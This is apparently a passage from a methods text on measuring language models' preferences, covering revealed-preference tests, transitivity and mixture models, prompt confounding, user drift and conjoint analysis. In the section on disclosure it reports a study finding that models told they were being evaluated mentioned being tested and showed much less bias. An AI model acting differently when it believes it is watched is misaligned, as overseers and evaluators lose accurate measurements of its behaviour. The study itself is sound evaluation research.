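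Failing the test is more informative, and it can rule out a claim about individuals even if no individual was seen in both conditions. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested whether people have the same preferences when single as when living in a couple. He compared the spending of single people with that of couples, without following anyone from one state to the other. Under some assumptions about how couples form, stable preferences limit how far their spending patterns can differ from those of single people. The differences exceeded those limits in the Dutch, Russian and Spanish data.

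### A field experiment with one budget per person

Some economists prefer to give each person only one budget. Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017), in *Testing consumer theory*, analysed letters that the Bavarian State Opera sent in 2006 to ask for donations to a youth project. Each letter offered one of five arrangements, assigned at random. In one, an anonymous donor added 50 cents to every euro given. In another, the donor added €20 to a gift of any size.

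A gift of €40 brings the project €60 under either offer, so the two budgets cross there. The 50% match adds more than the flat €20 to gifts above €40 and less to gifts below it. If everyone is consistent, the share of people who give more than €40 should be at least as high under the 50% match. This is another form of the condition a + b ≤ 1. Thirteen of the study's fourteen comparisons between groups agreed with the theory. The exception involved an offer to match only gifts above €50, where donations bunched just above that amount.

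Adena and colleagues argue that a between-subject design is strictly better for testing revealed preference. In a within-subject design, the same person faces different budgets at different times, and their income, savings, working hours or the prices of other goods may change in between. Two choices could then conflict even if the person's preferences stayed the same.

This design could not directly show how many individuals were inconsistent, because each person received only one offer. The researchers instead used a statistical model to predict what each person would have given under another offer. The model predicted that 88 of 466 donors would violate GARP, and the study based its conclusion that at least 80% of donors were consistent on that prediction.

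That figure depends on how accurate the predictions are. In one comparison, 48 people had given less than €40 under the 50% match, and the model predicted that 46 of them would have given more than €40 under the flat €20 offer. The model had little information about each person beyond their sex, whether they lived in Munich and which opera tickets they had bought. Such a model tends to predict a fairly typical gift for everyone, so a person who gave unusually little can look inconsistent merely because nothing in the data marked them as a small giver.

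The argument for the between-subject design mostly does not apply to language models. A fixed version of a model has no income or savings that change between menus, and a researcher can present every budget to the model in the same starting state. The argument does apply to a deployed agent whose memory or underlying model changes during the experiment, but restoring a saved copy before each menu solves that problem too.

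### Pairing fresh runs of one model

Now suppose that the 70% and 60% come from a single language model that chose from each budget many times, each time in a fresh context. The researcher might pair the first run on one budget with the first run on the other, the second with the second, and so on, then count the pairs that violate GARP. Because the runs are independent, the expected rate is a × b, or 42%. Any other way of pairing them would give the same expected rate, so the count adds no information beyond a and b.

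The results do not show that 42% of agents were inconsistent, because models with different shares of inconsistent runs can produce the same results. One model might adopt one of two consistent orderings at random at the start of each run. One ordering would lead it to the inner part of the first line and the outer part of the second, and the other would do the reverse. Both a and b would be 50%, and a quarter of the pairs would violate GARP, although every run followed a consistent ordering. Another model might start half its runs in a state that would lead it to the inner part of both lines, and the other half in a state that would lead it to the outer part of both. It would produce the same percentages, but half of its runs would be inconsistent.

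When the model answers with a single token, there may be nothing more to discover. The runs start from identical text and differ only in the random draw that picks the token, so no run contains a hidden answer to the menu it didn't include. If the model reasons first, its reasoning could commit it to one ordering, but we can't check this if the run ends after one choice.

The rate of violations within a real conversation may even fall outside the bounds, because the bounds assume that choosing from one menu does not affect the choice from the other. For example, the model might pick from the inner part of the first line 70% of the time, and doing so might lower its chance of picking from the inner part of the second line from 60% to 20%. Then 14% of conversations would violate GARP, which is below the lower bound of 30%.

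The test for a random utility model is still informative about the AI model's choice probabilities. Because 70% and 60% add up to more than 100%, the AI model cannot be drawing a new consistent utility function for each run from the same distribution for both budgets and then maximising it. This conclusion applies to the weights under one prompt and does not depend on how the researcher pairs the runs.

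Pairing runs is informative when something, such as a persona, persists from one run to the next. Suppose half of a model's personas pick from the inner part 90% of the time on both lines, while the other half do so 50% of the time on the first line and 30% on the second. The averages are again 70% and 60%. But if the researcher pairs runs from the same persona, the violation rate is 81% for the first half and 15% for the second, or 48% overall. The 6 points above 42% are the covariance between the two rates across personas, which is positive because personas that favour the inner part of one line also tend to favour the inner part of the other. Within each persona, the runs are independent, so the 81% and the 15% reflect independent sampling, as the original 42% did.

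### Averages that look more consistent than their parts

Researchers also lose information about how a model's choices relate to one another when they average its answers over several conditions. Wasson and colleagues tested whether language models' moral choices are transitive, then repeated the tests on averaged answers to see what averaging hides.

The researchers used seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty, liberty and physical care, and represented each with a one-sentence description of someone violating it. Seven principles make 21 pairs. To cover violations of different severity, they used six blocks of descriptions, from the most severe to the least. They presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each of five models, or 60 sets in all.

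Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the loose test for a single ordering. Only 8 passed the stricter version, which requires the model to choose the higher-ranked option in every pair at least 90% of the time. The mixture test, which 13 sets passed, requires some weighted combination of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven principles to give exactly the observed probabilities.

| Model | Sets that fit one ordering at 90% (of 12) | Sets that fit a mixture (of 12) | Average of all 12 sets fits a mixture |
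|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0 | No |

Four models have averages that fit a mixture, and those averages also fit a single ordering in the loose sense. Gemini is the most striking case, because none of its 12 sets fits a mixture but their average does.

If several sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of orderings, their average does too, because the researcher can average the mixtures. But sets that do not fit a mixture can also average to one that does. For example, the earlier agent that always takes the first option listed chooses in a cycle if the pairs appear as x or y, y or z, and z or x, and in the opposite cycle if the researcher reverses every pair. Neither set of choices fits a mixture, but their average is 50% for every pair, which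 fits an equal mixture of the orderings x, y, z and z, y, x. Averaging over the two orders removes position bias from the estimate, but here it also makes an agent with no preferences look like one that switches between two coherent orderings.

Averaging choice probabilities can create or destroy a fit with a single ordering. Wasson and colleagues give an example with the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z, and x over z. The values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 fit the ordering x, y, z, and the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit the ordering y, z, x. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle in which x is usually chosen over y, y over z, and z over x.

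The averaged rankings of the four models were also very similar. All four treated violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. In every block, however, human raters had judged the physical-care violation to be more severe than the loyalty violation, so the models may have been responding to how bad each act was rather than to which principle it violated. The similar rankings therefore do not establish that the models share a moral hierarchy. This does not affect the transitivity tests, which depend only on whether the 21 probabilities in a set are consistent with one another.

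An average over blocks and orders can still correctly summarize how a model chose on average, but it does not show that the model followed the average ranking in any particular set.

### One ordering or several?

Chawla and colleagues reached a more favourable view of mixtures. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items, with four versions of the prompt, both presentation orders and random labels. In one task the models judged jokes, and in another they decided whom a runaway car should hit. In the other two tasks, which had correct answers, they judged which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

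They first tested whether one ordering with random error could explain the choices, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The condition holds if each option has a fixed score and the model adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score before picking the higher total. The chance of picking x over y then depends only on the gap between their scores, and rises with it. The gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either.

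Nearly all sets of choices violated the condition by more than chance would explain, and the violations remained when the researchers analysed each prompt and presentation order separately. This is good evidence against the hypothesis that each option has a fixed score with independent, identically distributed noise.

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity is not evidence against random utility models in general. Chawla and colleagues say it is because they reserve the name for models with this kind of noise. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) uses the standard, broader definition, under which any probability distribution over rankings counts. The population in Condorcet's paradox fits that definition but violates strong stochastic transitivity, because two thirds of its members prefer x to y and two thirds prefer y to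 z, but only one third prefer x to z.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each choice, their model draws one ordering at random. It usually picks the option that ranks higher in that ordering, with more errors when the two scores are close, but sometimes it picks at random. To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden choices. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering in most comparisons. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

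The number of orderings varied widely. In the car dilemmas, one ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9, close to the maximum the method allowed. In simulations with known orderings, the method recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five, so the details of DeepSeek's orderings are uncertain.

A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest city on the list in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Denver's population is a matter of fact, so these rankings cannot reasonably reflect different value systems. Chawla and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to persistent confusion about particular items. Confusion about what the options involve might also produce several orderings in moral choices.

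The studies' seemingly conflicting results on mixtures can both hold for the same model, because one study tests for an exact fit and the other compares predictions. The single noisy ordering and the mixture that Chawla and colleagues compared are both random utility models in the broad sense. If a set of choice probabilities fails the exact mixture test, neither can describe it perfectly, but the mixture may still come closer and so predict better.

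The exact test is also very strict. If a model picks x over y 99% of the time and y over z 99% of the time, it must pick x over z at least 98% of the time to fit a mixture. A model that did so 95% of the time would fail, though few people would call it incoherent. Wasson and colleagues recorded only whether each set passed, so their count does not separate slight failures from serious ones.

The two studies also collected and analysed choices differently. Wasson and colleagues used first-token probabilities, with reasoning switched off, and analysed the two presentation orders separately. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, which for some models came after reasoning, and fitted their mixtures to choices pooled over prompts and orders. Pooling alone can make a mixture fit well, so some of their orderings may reflect different prompts or positions. A fair comparison would run both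 tests on the same choices from the same models, keeping each prompt and order separate.

Even a perfect fit would not show which orderings a model uses. If a model picks each option half the time from every pair of x, y and z, it could be switching between the ordering x, y, z and its reverse, switching between y, z, x and its reverse, or choosing at random. Kitamura and Stoye make the same point about consumers, whose choice shares could come from many different distributions of utility. Chawla and colleagues can estimate particular orderings only because they assume a specific mathematical form for the errors, and they acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like extra orderings. They suggest looking for independent evidence in the models' written reasoning or internal activity, which might show whether a model followed one of the estimated orderings on a particular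 run.

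## Keeping conditions comparable when prompts are randomised

Random assignment lets a researcher compare two groups because, apart from chance, they differ only in the condition they received. With people, it tends to balance even the traits that nobody measures. If a researcher randomly shows shoppers a price of $5 or $9, each group will contain about the same share of wealthy people and regular buyers, because the shoppers had those traits before they saw the price.

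When a language model plays a shopper, only the prompt describes that shopper. If the prompt leaves out the shopper's income and the kind of shop, the price is one of the few clues to either, so a higher price may lead the model to play a wealthier shopper in a more expensive shop. The researcher randomised only the price, but the high-price and low-price runs may then also differ in income and kind of shop, which could affect the choice, a problem called confounding.

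### A demand curve that rises before it falls

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked the July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini whether it would buy each of 40 grocery and household products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the product's regular price. They ran each combination of product and price 50 separate times. They also surveyed 1,000 Americans, nine of whom they later excluded. Each person answered one question about every product, at a random price.

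As the price rose, the share of people willing to buy fell, but the share of the model's responses in favour of buying first rose and then fell. Leaving out the price of zero, which shoppers rarely see, did not remove the initial rise.

In other prompts, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in missing details. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and a competing product, and a later expiry date. In a real pricing experiment, none of these would depend on the price the researcher picked. Because the model filled in these details and made its purchase decisions in separate runs, the results don't show that the details caused the inverted U.

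*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and had the model write out its reasoning. The model often treated a price of zero as a mistake and declined to buy. This helps explain why the curve starts low, but not why the original curve kept its shape without the zero price.

### Setting a price and observing one

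Gui and Toubia's first prompt was a blind prompt, meaning it included one price but not the fact that the researchers had picked it at random. They argue that such a prompt can be read as two different questions. Let D be the price and Y the decision to buy. The first question is how likely a purchase is when someone sets the price to D and changes nothing else, written P(Y | do(D)). The second is how likely a purchase is when the price happens to be D, written P(Y | D).

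Suppose half of all shops are ordinary and half are expensive. Ordinary shops charge $5 for a product 90% of the time and $9 the other 10%, while expensive shops do the reverse. The first two rows of the table give the chance that a shopper buys, and the other two follow from them.

| | At $5 | At $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shop | 60% | 10% |
| Expensive shop | 90% | 50% |
| All shops, if a researcher sets the price | 75% | 30% |
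| All shops, at the prices they normally charge | 63% | 46% |

Raising the price from $5 to $9 in every shop cuts the chance of a purchase by 45 percentage points. In ordinary sales records the difference is only 17 points, because shoppers who see the $9 price are mostly in expensive shops, where people are willing to pay more.

A language model learns mainly from descriptions of a world in which sellers have reasons for their prices, so its answer to a blind prompt may be closer to P(Y | D). Gui and Toubia also prove that no model can correctly answer two questions that produce the same prompt but have different correct answers, because one response cannot match both. A more capable model may be better at guessing which question the researcher meant, but it cannot remove the ambiguity.

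### Telling the model that the price is random

Gui and Toubia's solution is to tell the model how the experiment is designed, including the range of prices and that the price is random. They tried this on OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, all now old. It reduced the average gap between the models' and people's purchase rates by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still large.

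The disclosed prompt also changed the model's role from a customer, as in the blind prompt, to an expert in predicting what customers do. Some of the improvement may have come from the new role.

The 2026 replication made a cleaner comparison by keeping its basic prompt and adding an introduction that described the 11 price levels. With the introduction, GPT-4o's purchase rate fell steadily from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also showed the human pattern with the introduction, though they had not with the blind prompt. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may respond differently.

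Disclosure was not enough in another experiment, where shoppers could judge a product's quality from how long other people queued for it. GPT-4o reproduced the human results only when the prompt also told it to update its beliefs using what it could observe. That instruction supplies the reasoning the experiment is meant to detect, so it would be a poor choice for studying the model's own preferences.

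### Filling in the missing details

A researcher can specify the details that the model might otherwise infer from the price, instead of disclosing the design. Gui and Toubia created 500 simulated shoppers for each product and kept their age, income and other demographic traits the same at every price. This improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it.

When the Coca-Cola prompt also fixed the price of a competing product at $8.26, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often ignore competing prices, but this prompt contained few other facts about the purchase. Focalism is psychologists' term for giving too much weight to whatever a description mentions. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found a less extreme pattern when a model chose between two brands of diapers. The model almost always picked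 Pampers when they cost less than the 30-cent Huggies, but it sometimes picked them at higher prices too.

Extra details can therefore make a simulation worse. In a further test, Gui and Toubia used data on people who had taken part in the same pricing study and answered many questions about themselves. With 14 demographic facts about each person, the average error in the model's purchase rates was about 23 percentage points. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced the error to 10 points, but adding ten more measures, such as numeracy and attitudes to risk, raised it to 20.

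People also infer details they aren't told. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, described at random as a democracy or not. They then asked about ten background facts, such as the country's region, main religion and trade with the United States ten years earlier. With the basic description, the two groups gave different answers on all ten, so they were imagining different kinds of country even though random assignment had made the groups themselves comparable.

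Asking people to treat the country as a general case did not help. Describing its trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those topics and closely related ones, but not about the others. In the most effective version, chance decided the type of government. An officer shot the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president died and the army took over, or the president survived and the country stayed democratic. This greatly reduced most of the differences in background beliefs, though the results then applied mainly to fragile democracies. Readers may also have felt sympathy for a president who survived.

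### When the simulated person changes

When a model plays a person, changing the experimental condition can also change the person it plays. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this user drift. Suppose a researcher asks a model to play the same 30-year-old man in conversations with two AI health coaches. If one coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete, while with the other it plays someone less active. If the less active man is more satisfied, the researcher cannot tell whether he had the better coach or was easier to please.

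To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use negative controls, which are questions whose answers the condition should not affect. For example, a conversation with a health coach should not change a person's race. For each simulated person, they compare the answers under the two conditions using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)|

Here A is the condition, and the sum covers every possible answer z. The total variation distance (TVD) is 0 if the answers have the same distribution under both conditions and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. Suppose a simulated person claims to be a Republican in 50% of runs, a Democrat in 30% and an independent in 20% under one condition, and 30%, 45% and 25% under the other. The differences are 20, 15 and 5 percentage points, and half their sum gives a TVD of 0.20.

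Lin and colleagues had six models, including Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, simulate people in two kinds of experiment. In the survey, the simulated people read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then gave their view on illegal immigration. In the other kind, they talked to an AI recommender biased for or against a book or film, then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. At first, the prompts specified only each person's age and sex.

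Answers to the negative controls differed substantially between conditions in most cases. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B showed very little drift when discussing films, which Lin and colleagues attribute to their weaker ability to infer a person from context. But Gemma 3 4B had an especially large total variation distance in the survey, so this weakness alone cannot explain the pattern.

Some of the measured distance may be due to chance rather than drift. If a simulated person gives each of two answers half the time under both conditions, the true TVD is zero. The measured TVD would still average about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition, as in most of these experiments, and about 0.25 with the five runs per condition used for Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher can estimate this chance level by randomly splitting the runs from one condition into two groups and measuring the TVD between them.

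Some of the survey's negative controls were also questionable. One asked how much priority the government should give to terrorism, after one group had read a statement that mentioned national security. The statement might change a real person's answer too, so a different answer would not necessarily mean that the simulated person had changed.

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person for more traits, such as income or trust in the government, after each condition. They pool the answers from both conditions, pick one set at random and add it to the person's description in both. They then start new conversations and measure the TVD again. They repeat this until the average TVD is low enough or they reach a maximum number of rounds.

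In the survey, this procedure eventually reduced the TVD, although adding region, income, education and marital status first increased it in several models. Adding religion and questions closely related to immigration then reduced it. The estimated effect of the statements changed over the early rounds before levelling off. In the book and film conversations, the procedure worked for many models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B.

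An example from Dafoe and colleagues shows how an added detail can make confounding worse. Suppose a researcher specifies that the imagined country is in the Middle East. The word "democracy" may then affect beliefs about the country's religion even more, because democracy and religion are more closely linked there than worldwide. Adding details can also change which people the model simulates, so the conditions may become comparable but no longer represent the population the researcher wanted to study.

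### When the model chooses for itself

When a model chooses for itself, there is no simulated person whose income or politics could change between prompts. But the model can still infer things about the options that the prompt doesn't state. It may take a high price as a sign of quality, or assume that a longer task matters more to the user. Whether this is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

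Suppose an agent is choosing a translation service. If it knows the quality, each extra dollar lowers the log-odds of choosing the service by 0.5. If it doesn't, it also takes a higher price as a sign of better quality, which raises the log-odds by 0.3 per dollar, so the net drop is only 0.2. If the agent initially chooses the service half the time, a $2 price rise reduces that to 27% when the menu states that the quality is unchanged, but only to 40% when the menu leaves out the quality.

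A seller who wants to predict sales from a listing with no quality rating needs the 40%, because the agent's inference affects those sales. For this purpose, the test prompt should include everything the agent would see in the real listing, such as reviews and competing prices. A researcher who wants to know how the agent weighs money against quality needs the 27%, because the 40% would make the agent seem less concerned about money than it is.

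The same issue affects budget experiments. GARP treats prices as limits on what the agent can afford, not as information about the goods. In the earlier example with a CCEI of 0.8, the agent bought more of whichever good was more expensive. If it took a high price to mean high quality, it may have had consistent preferences but believed the goods differed between the two questions. A researcher can reduce this risk by stating the quality of each good, or by explaining that the prices are random and unrelated to quality.

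Negative controls can still help, but their questions should be about the options. The researcher can show the menu to a separate copy of the agent and ask how accurate the translations will be or what competing services charge. If the answers change with the price, the researcher knows which beliefs the price affects and can decide whether to hold them fixed.

Changing a prompt's wording can affect a model even when the change has no bearing on the options. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that replacing one word in a prompt also changes its grammar and word statistics, so the effect may not come from the attribute the researcher meant to change. One remedy is to express the same change in several ways and check whether the effect is stable.

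### What disclosure may cost

Telling a model about an experiment can change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' values bias their answers, using prompts that contained a note about a donation. When the researchers told some of the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour, those models more often mentioned being tested, and their bias fell greatly. A researcher who used only that version would have greatly underestimated the models' bias under the ordinary prompt.

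This warning was more direct than Gui and Toubia's description of random prices, so the two may not have the same effect. *Value Leakage* shows that awareness of a test can matter, but it doesn't show that every disclosed prompt has this effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the related point that disclosure in Gui and Toubia's method may make it easier to attribute a difference in answers to the price, but the model's decision process may no longer be the one the researcher set out to study.

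Researchers often avoid showing human participants more than one condition for fear that they will guess the hypothesis. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, tested this concern by showing 72 psychology students both conditions of three well-known experiments. Only 3%, 7% and 32% of the students identified any part of the hypothesis in the respective experiments, although 88% did so for a simple practice example. These results are somewhat reassuring about human subjects, but a language model may recognise a well-known experiment from its training data.

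A researcher can explain that a price is random without announcing an experiment, by making the random process part of the situation. For example, the researcher could write in the prompt that a marketplace is running a promotion in which a lottery sets each service's price, with every whole-dollar price from $2 to $10 equally likely. This resembles the story about the president, but it suits prices better because a lottery can produce any of them.

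Dafoe and colleagues describe a study in which people imagined winning or losing a lottery for a free childcare place at work. The two groups still had somewhat different beliefs about the employer, perhaps because winners assumed that there were more places, so it is important for the prompt to state the odds. An agent might also find it strange that a lottery set the price, so the researcher should check its beliefs about quality here too.

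To measure how disclosure affects the agent's choices, the researcher can run the price experiment with no explanation, with the lottery, and with an announcement that the agent is in an experiment with random prices. Suppose a $2 price rise lowers the agent's chance of choosing a service by 10 percentage points with no explanation, 22 with the lottery and 23 with the announcement. Knowing about the experiment then seems to add little to the effect of knowing that the price is random. If the figures were 10, 22 and 5, the announcement would probably have changed the agent's behaviour in some other way.

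### Ratings from separate contexts

Conditions can also be hard to compare because subjects in different conditions use the response scale differently. In a 1999 experiment, Birnbaum asked separate groups of people to rate the size of a number from 1 (very, very small) to 10 (very, very large). The group that rated 9 gave a higher average rating than the group that rated 221. Birnbaum's explanation was that 9 seems large next to other single-digit numbers, while 221 seems small next to other three-digit ones.

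Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, found a different cause. They reproduced the result on the original scale, with average ratings of 6.1 for the number 9 and 4.5 for 221. But more than half of the people who saw 9 rated it exactly 9, apparently because they confused the scale with the range of numbers they were judging. In other groups, 221 received the higher rating both on a slider without numbers and on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

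Birnbaum's broader warning still held. On the slider, people rated 9 higher than 009 and −2 higher than 2. Leong and colleagues suggest that people compared these numbers with different ones, because leading zeros made them think of larger numbers and the minus sign made them think of negative numbers.

These experiments tested people, but they suggest a risk for any study that collects a model's ratings in fresh contexts. Suppose a model rates a short proofreading job 8 out of 10 in one run and a long research project 6 out of 10 in another. It may have compared the first with other small chores and the second with other research projects, so the ratings don't show that it would choose the proofreading over the research. Using the same weights in both runs doesn't solve the problem, because neither run contained both tasks. Showing several tasks in one conversation would let the model compare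 them directly, but earlier answers could then influence later ones.

Asking the agent to choose between the two tasks in a single menu avoids the problem of differing scales. If a study needs ratings, the researcher can include the same few reference tasks in every prompt and check whether the ranking stays the same on a different scale.

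## What conjoint designs identify when a language model answers

If an agent picks a short coding task over a long editing task, the choice does not show whether the topic or the length attracted it. A conjoint experiment can separate the two. The researcher describes each option by several attributes, varies all of them at random and asks the agent to choose. From many such choices, the researcher can estimate how much each attribute changes the chance that the agent picks an option.

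Market researchers have used conjoint analysis since the early 1970s. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) worked out what the method can establish without any assumption about how people make decisions. In one of their experiments, 311 people each saw six pairs of imaginary candidates for US president and picked one from each pair. The candidates differed in eight attributes, including age, religion, income and military service. These attributes can be combined into 186,624 different candidates, but the participants judged only 1,733 pairs. That was too few to estimate the appeal of each candidate, so the researchers estimated the average effect of each attribute instead.

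### The average effect of an attribute

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the chance that an agent picks an option when one attribute of that option changes. Let P(a, r; o) be the probability that the agent picks an option with level a of the attribute and other attributes r when the alternative is o. The AMCE of changing the attribute from a₀ to a₁ is

AMCE = Σ p(r, o) × [P(a₁, r; o) − P(a₀, r; o)].

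The sum covers every combination of r and o, and p(r, o) is the weight the researcher gives to each one, usually its frequency in the experiment.

If the researcher draws every attribute independently, the estimated effect of shortness, for example, is the share of short tasks that the agent picked minus the share of long tasks it picked. The calculation is more complicated in experiments that exclude unrealistic combinations. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues never showed a doctor with less than two years of college. To estimate the effect of profession, they therefore had to compare professions among immigrants with the same education and then average the results.

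The alternative is also random, so a short task may be paired with another short task. The AMCE compares how often short and long tasks are each chosen over random alternatives, not how often a short task is chosen over a long one. If the two lengths are equally common, half the alternatives have the same length as the task they are paired with. The AMCE therefore cannot exceed 0.50, even if the model always chooses a short task over a long one.

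The AMCE's definition includes the weights p(r, o), so the same agent can have a different AMCE when the mix of options changes. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend weighting all combinations equally unless there is a good reason not to, and they warn that a researcher could exaggerate an effect by choosing convenient weights. The AMCE also depends on which attributes are listed, because agents may guess at those they aren't shown. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* that adding an attribute can change what the effect of another one means.

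### Which assumptions a fresh context secures

To estimate an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the researcher has to assume that earlier tasks do not affect later choices, that the order of the options does not matter, and that the attributes are randomly assigned.

A fresh context for each task rules out carryover. Hainmueller and colleagues advise researchers who suspect carryover in a survey to give each person a single task or analyse only the first. Both options are expensive with people, because recruiting a participant usually costs more than asking another question, but a researcher can start a new run of a language model for every task. The model version also has to stay the same throughout.

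The researcher's program randomizes the attributes, so a fresh context does not help with the randomization assumption. It is worth checking that each level appears about as often as intended, both overall and alongside each level of the other attributes.

Researchers still need to test whether the order of the options matters, because a model can have a position bias in a fresh context too. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest checking whether the estimated effects differ between the option listed first and the one listed second. This check can miss even an extreme bias. If an agent always takes the first option, every attribute has an AMCE of zero in both positions, so the check finds no difference. Researchers should therefore also count how often the agent picks the first option.

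Randomising the order of the options prevents position bias from favouring any attribute, but the bias still shrinks the estimates. If an agent always chooses the shorter task, the AMCE of short is 0.50. If it takes the first option in half its runs regardless of content, the AMCE falls to 0.25. The agent then appears to care less about length, even though it still chooses the shorter task in all its other runs.

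The order of the attributes within each description can matter too. In the candidate experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues drew a random order for each person and kept it for all six pairs, so that people didn't have to find each attribute again. With a language model, a researcher can draw a new order for every run.

If these checks pass, the experiment identifies average effects for one model, under one prompt and one distribution of attributes. It identifies these effects whether or not the model's preferences are consistent, so it can't show that they are.

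### An average that most runs contradict

Suppose every task is either coding or editing and either short or long, with all four kinds equally common. In 60% of runs, the model prefers coding to editing, and prefers the short task only when both tasks have the same topic. In the other 40%, it prefers long tasks to short ones, and prefers coding only when both tasks are the same length.

In the runs where topic comes first, length matters only when the two topics match, which happens in half of all pairs. In those pairs, a short task wins 75% of the time, because it always beats a long task and wins half the time against another short one. A long task wins 25% of the time. The AMCE of short is half of that 50-point difference, or +0.25. In the runs where length comes first, a short task wins 25% of the time and a long one 75%, whatever the topics, so the AMCE is −0.50. Pooling all the runs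 gives

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × (−0.50) = −0.05.

The pooled AMCE suggests a slight preference for long tasks, although most runs favour short ones when the topics match. The table shows the results for every kind of pair where the lengths differ.

| Short task | Long task | Runs that pick the short task |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 60% |
| Editing | Editing | 60% |
| Coding | Editing | 60% |
| Editing | Coding | 0% |

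The short task wins a majority of runs in three of the four rows, but its average win rate is only 45%. The short coding task would beat each of the other three tasks in a majority vote of the runs, but the long coding task wins more often on average because it beats both editing tasks every time.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference even when every voter is rational. It is therefore a mistake to read AMCEs as evidence of what most voters want, as political scientists have often done. In the example, the 40% of runs that favour long tasks have more influence on the average because length decides all their choices, while it only breaks ties for the other 60%.

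Defenders of the AMCE agree that it does not measure majority preference but argue that it was never meant to. If two candidates are drawn from the same distribution as the profiles in the experiment, the AMCE is an attribute's average effect on a candidate's vote share, whatever form voters' preferences take. Defenders also argue that such a measure should reflect how strongly voters care about an attribute, because real candidates differ in many ways at once. Most voters might favour a right-handed candidate over an otherwise identical left-handed one, but handedness would decide hardly any real votes. Counting the voters who prefer right-handers would make handedness look important, while its AMCE would be close to zero.

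The right measure for an AI agent depends on the decision. If a company adds a task to a random mix and wants the model to pick it as often as possible, the AMCE is useful because it shows that making the task long raises its share of picks by five percentage points. If the company will offer short and long versions of the same task side by side, it needs to know that the model picks the short one 60% of the time.

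The AMCE can also change sign when the mix of tasks changes. If 90% of the tasks were coding, the topics would match more often, so length would break more ties. The AMCE of short would rise from −0.05 to about +0.05, even though every run kept the same preferences.

A standard test for interactions would not reveal the problem, because it compares the effect of shortness in coding tasks with its effect in editing tasks, and here both are −0.05. To find it, the researcher has to compare pairs with matching topics, where the effect is +0.10, with pairs whose topics differ, where it is −0.20.

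### Different agents behind the same zero

Suppose an attribute has three equally common levels and its AMCEs are all zero. The agent may be indifferent between the levels, or it may choose by the position of the options. It may also choose in a strict cycle, where each level beats one of the others and loses to the third, so all three win equally often. A conjoint estimate therefore cannot establish indifference or test transitivity.

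Nonzero effects do not give a full ordering either. If coding has an AMCE of +0.3 and short has one of +0.1, the agent would probably choose a long coding task over a short editing task, but the averages are compatible with either choice. The researcher would need to offer that pair to find out.

The estimates may also fail to predict choices from menus unlike those in the experiment. One example is a menu of three tasks, since a third option can change a model's odds between the other two. Another is a menu whose options differ in only one attribute, which is rare when the researcher varies many attributes at random.

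### Strength of preference and noise

Researchers who want to predict choices from particular menus often fit a logit model to conjoint data. It is the same kind of random utility model as the one for token scores, except that each option's utility is usually a sum of contributions from its attributes. If u(x) and u(y) are the utilities of two options and σ is the size of the noise, the chance of picking x is

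P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(x) − u(y)] / σ)).

This probability depends only on the ratio of the utility difference to σ. A difference of 1 with σ = 1 gives x a 73% chance, and so does a difference of 2 with σ = 2. The same choice data can therefore come from a mild preference with little noise or a strong one with more noise. Researchers usually set σ to 1, so each coefficient measures the strength of a preference relative to noise.

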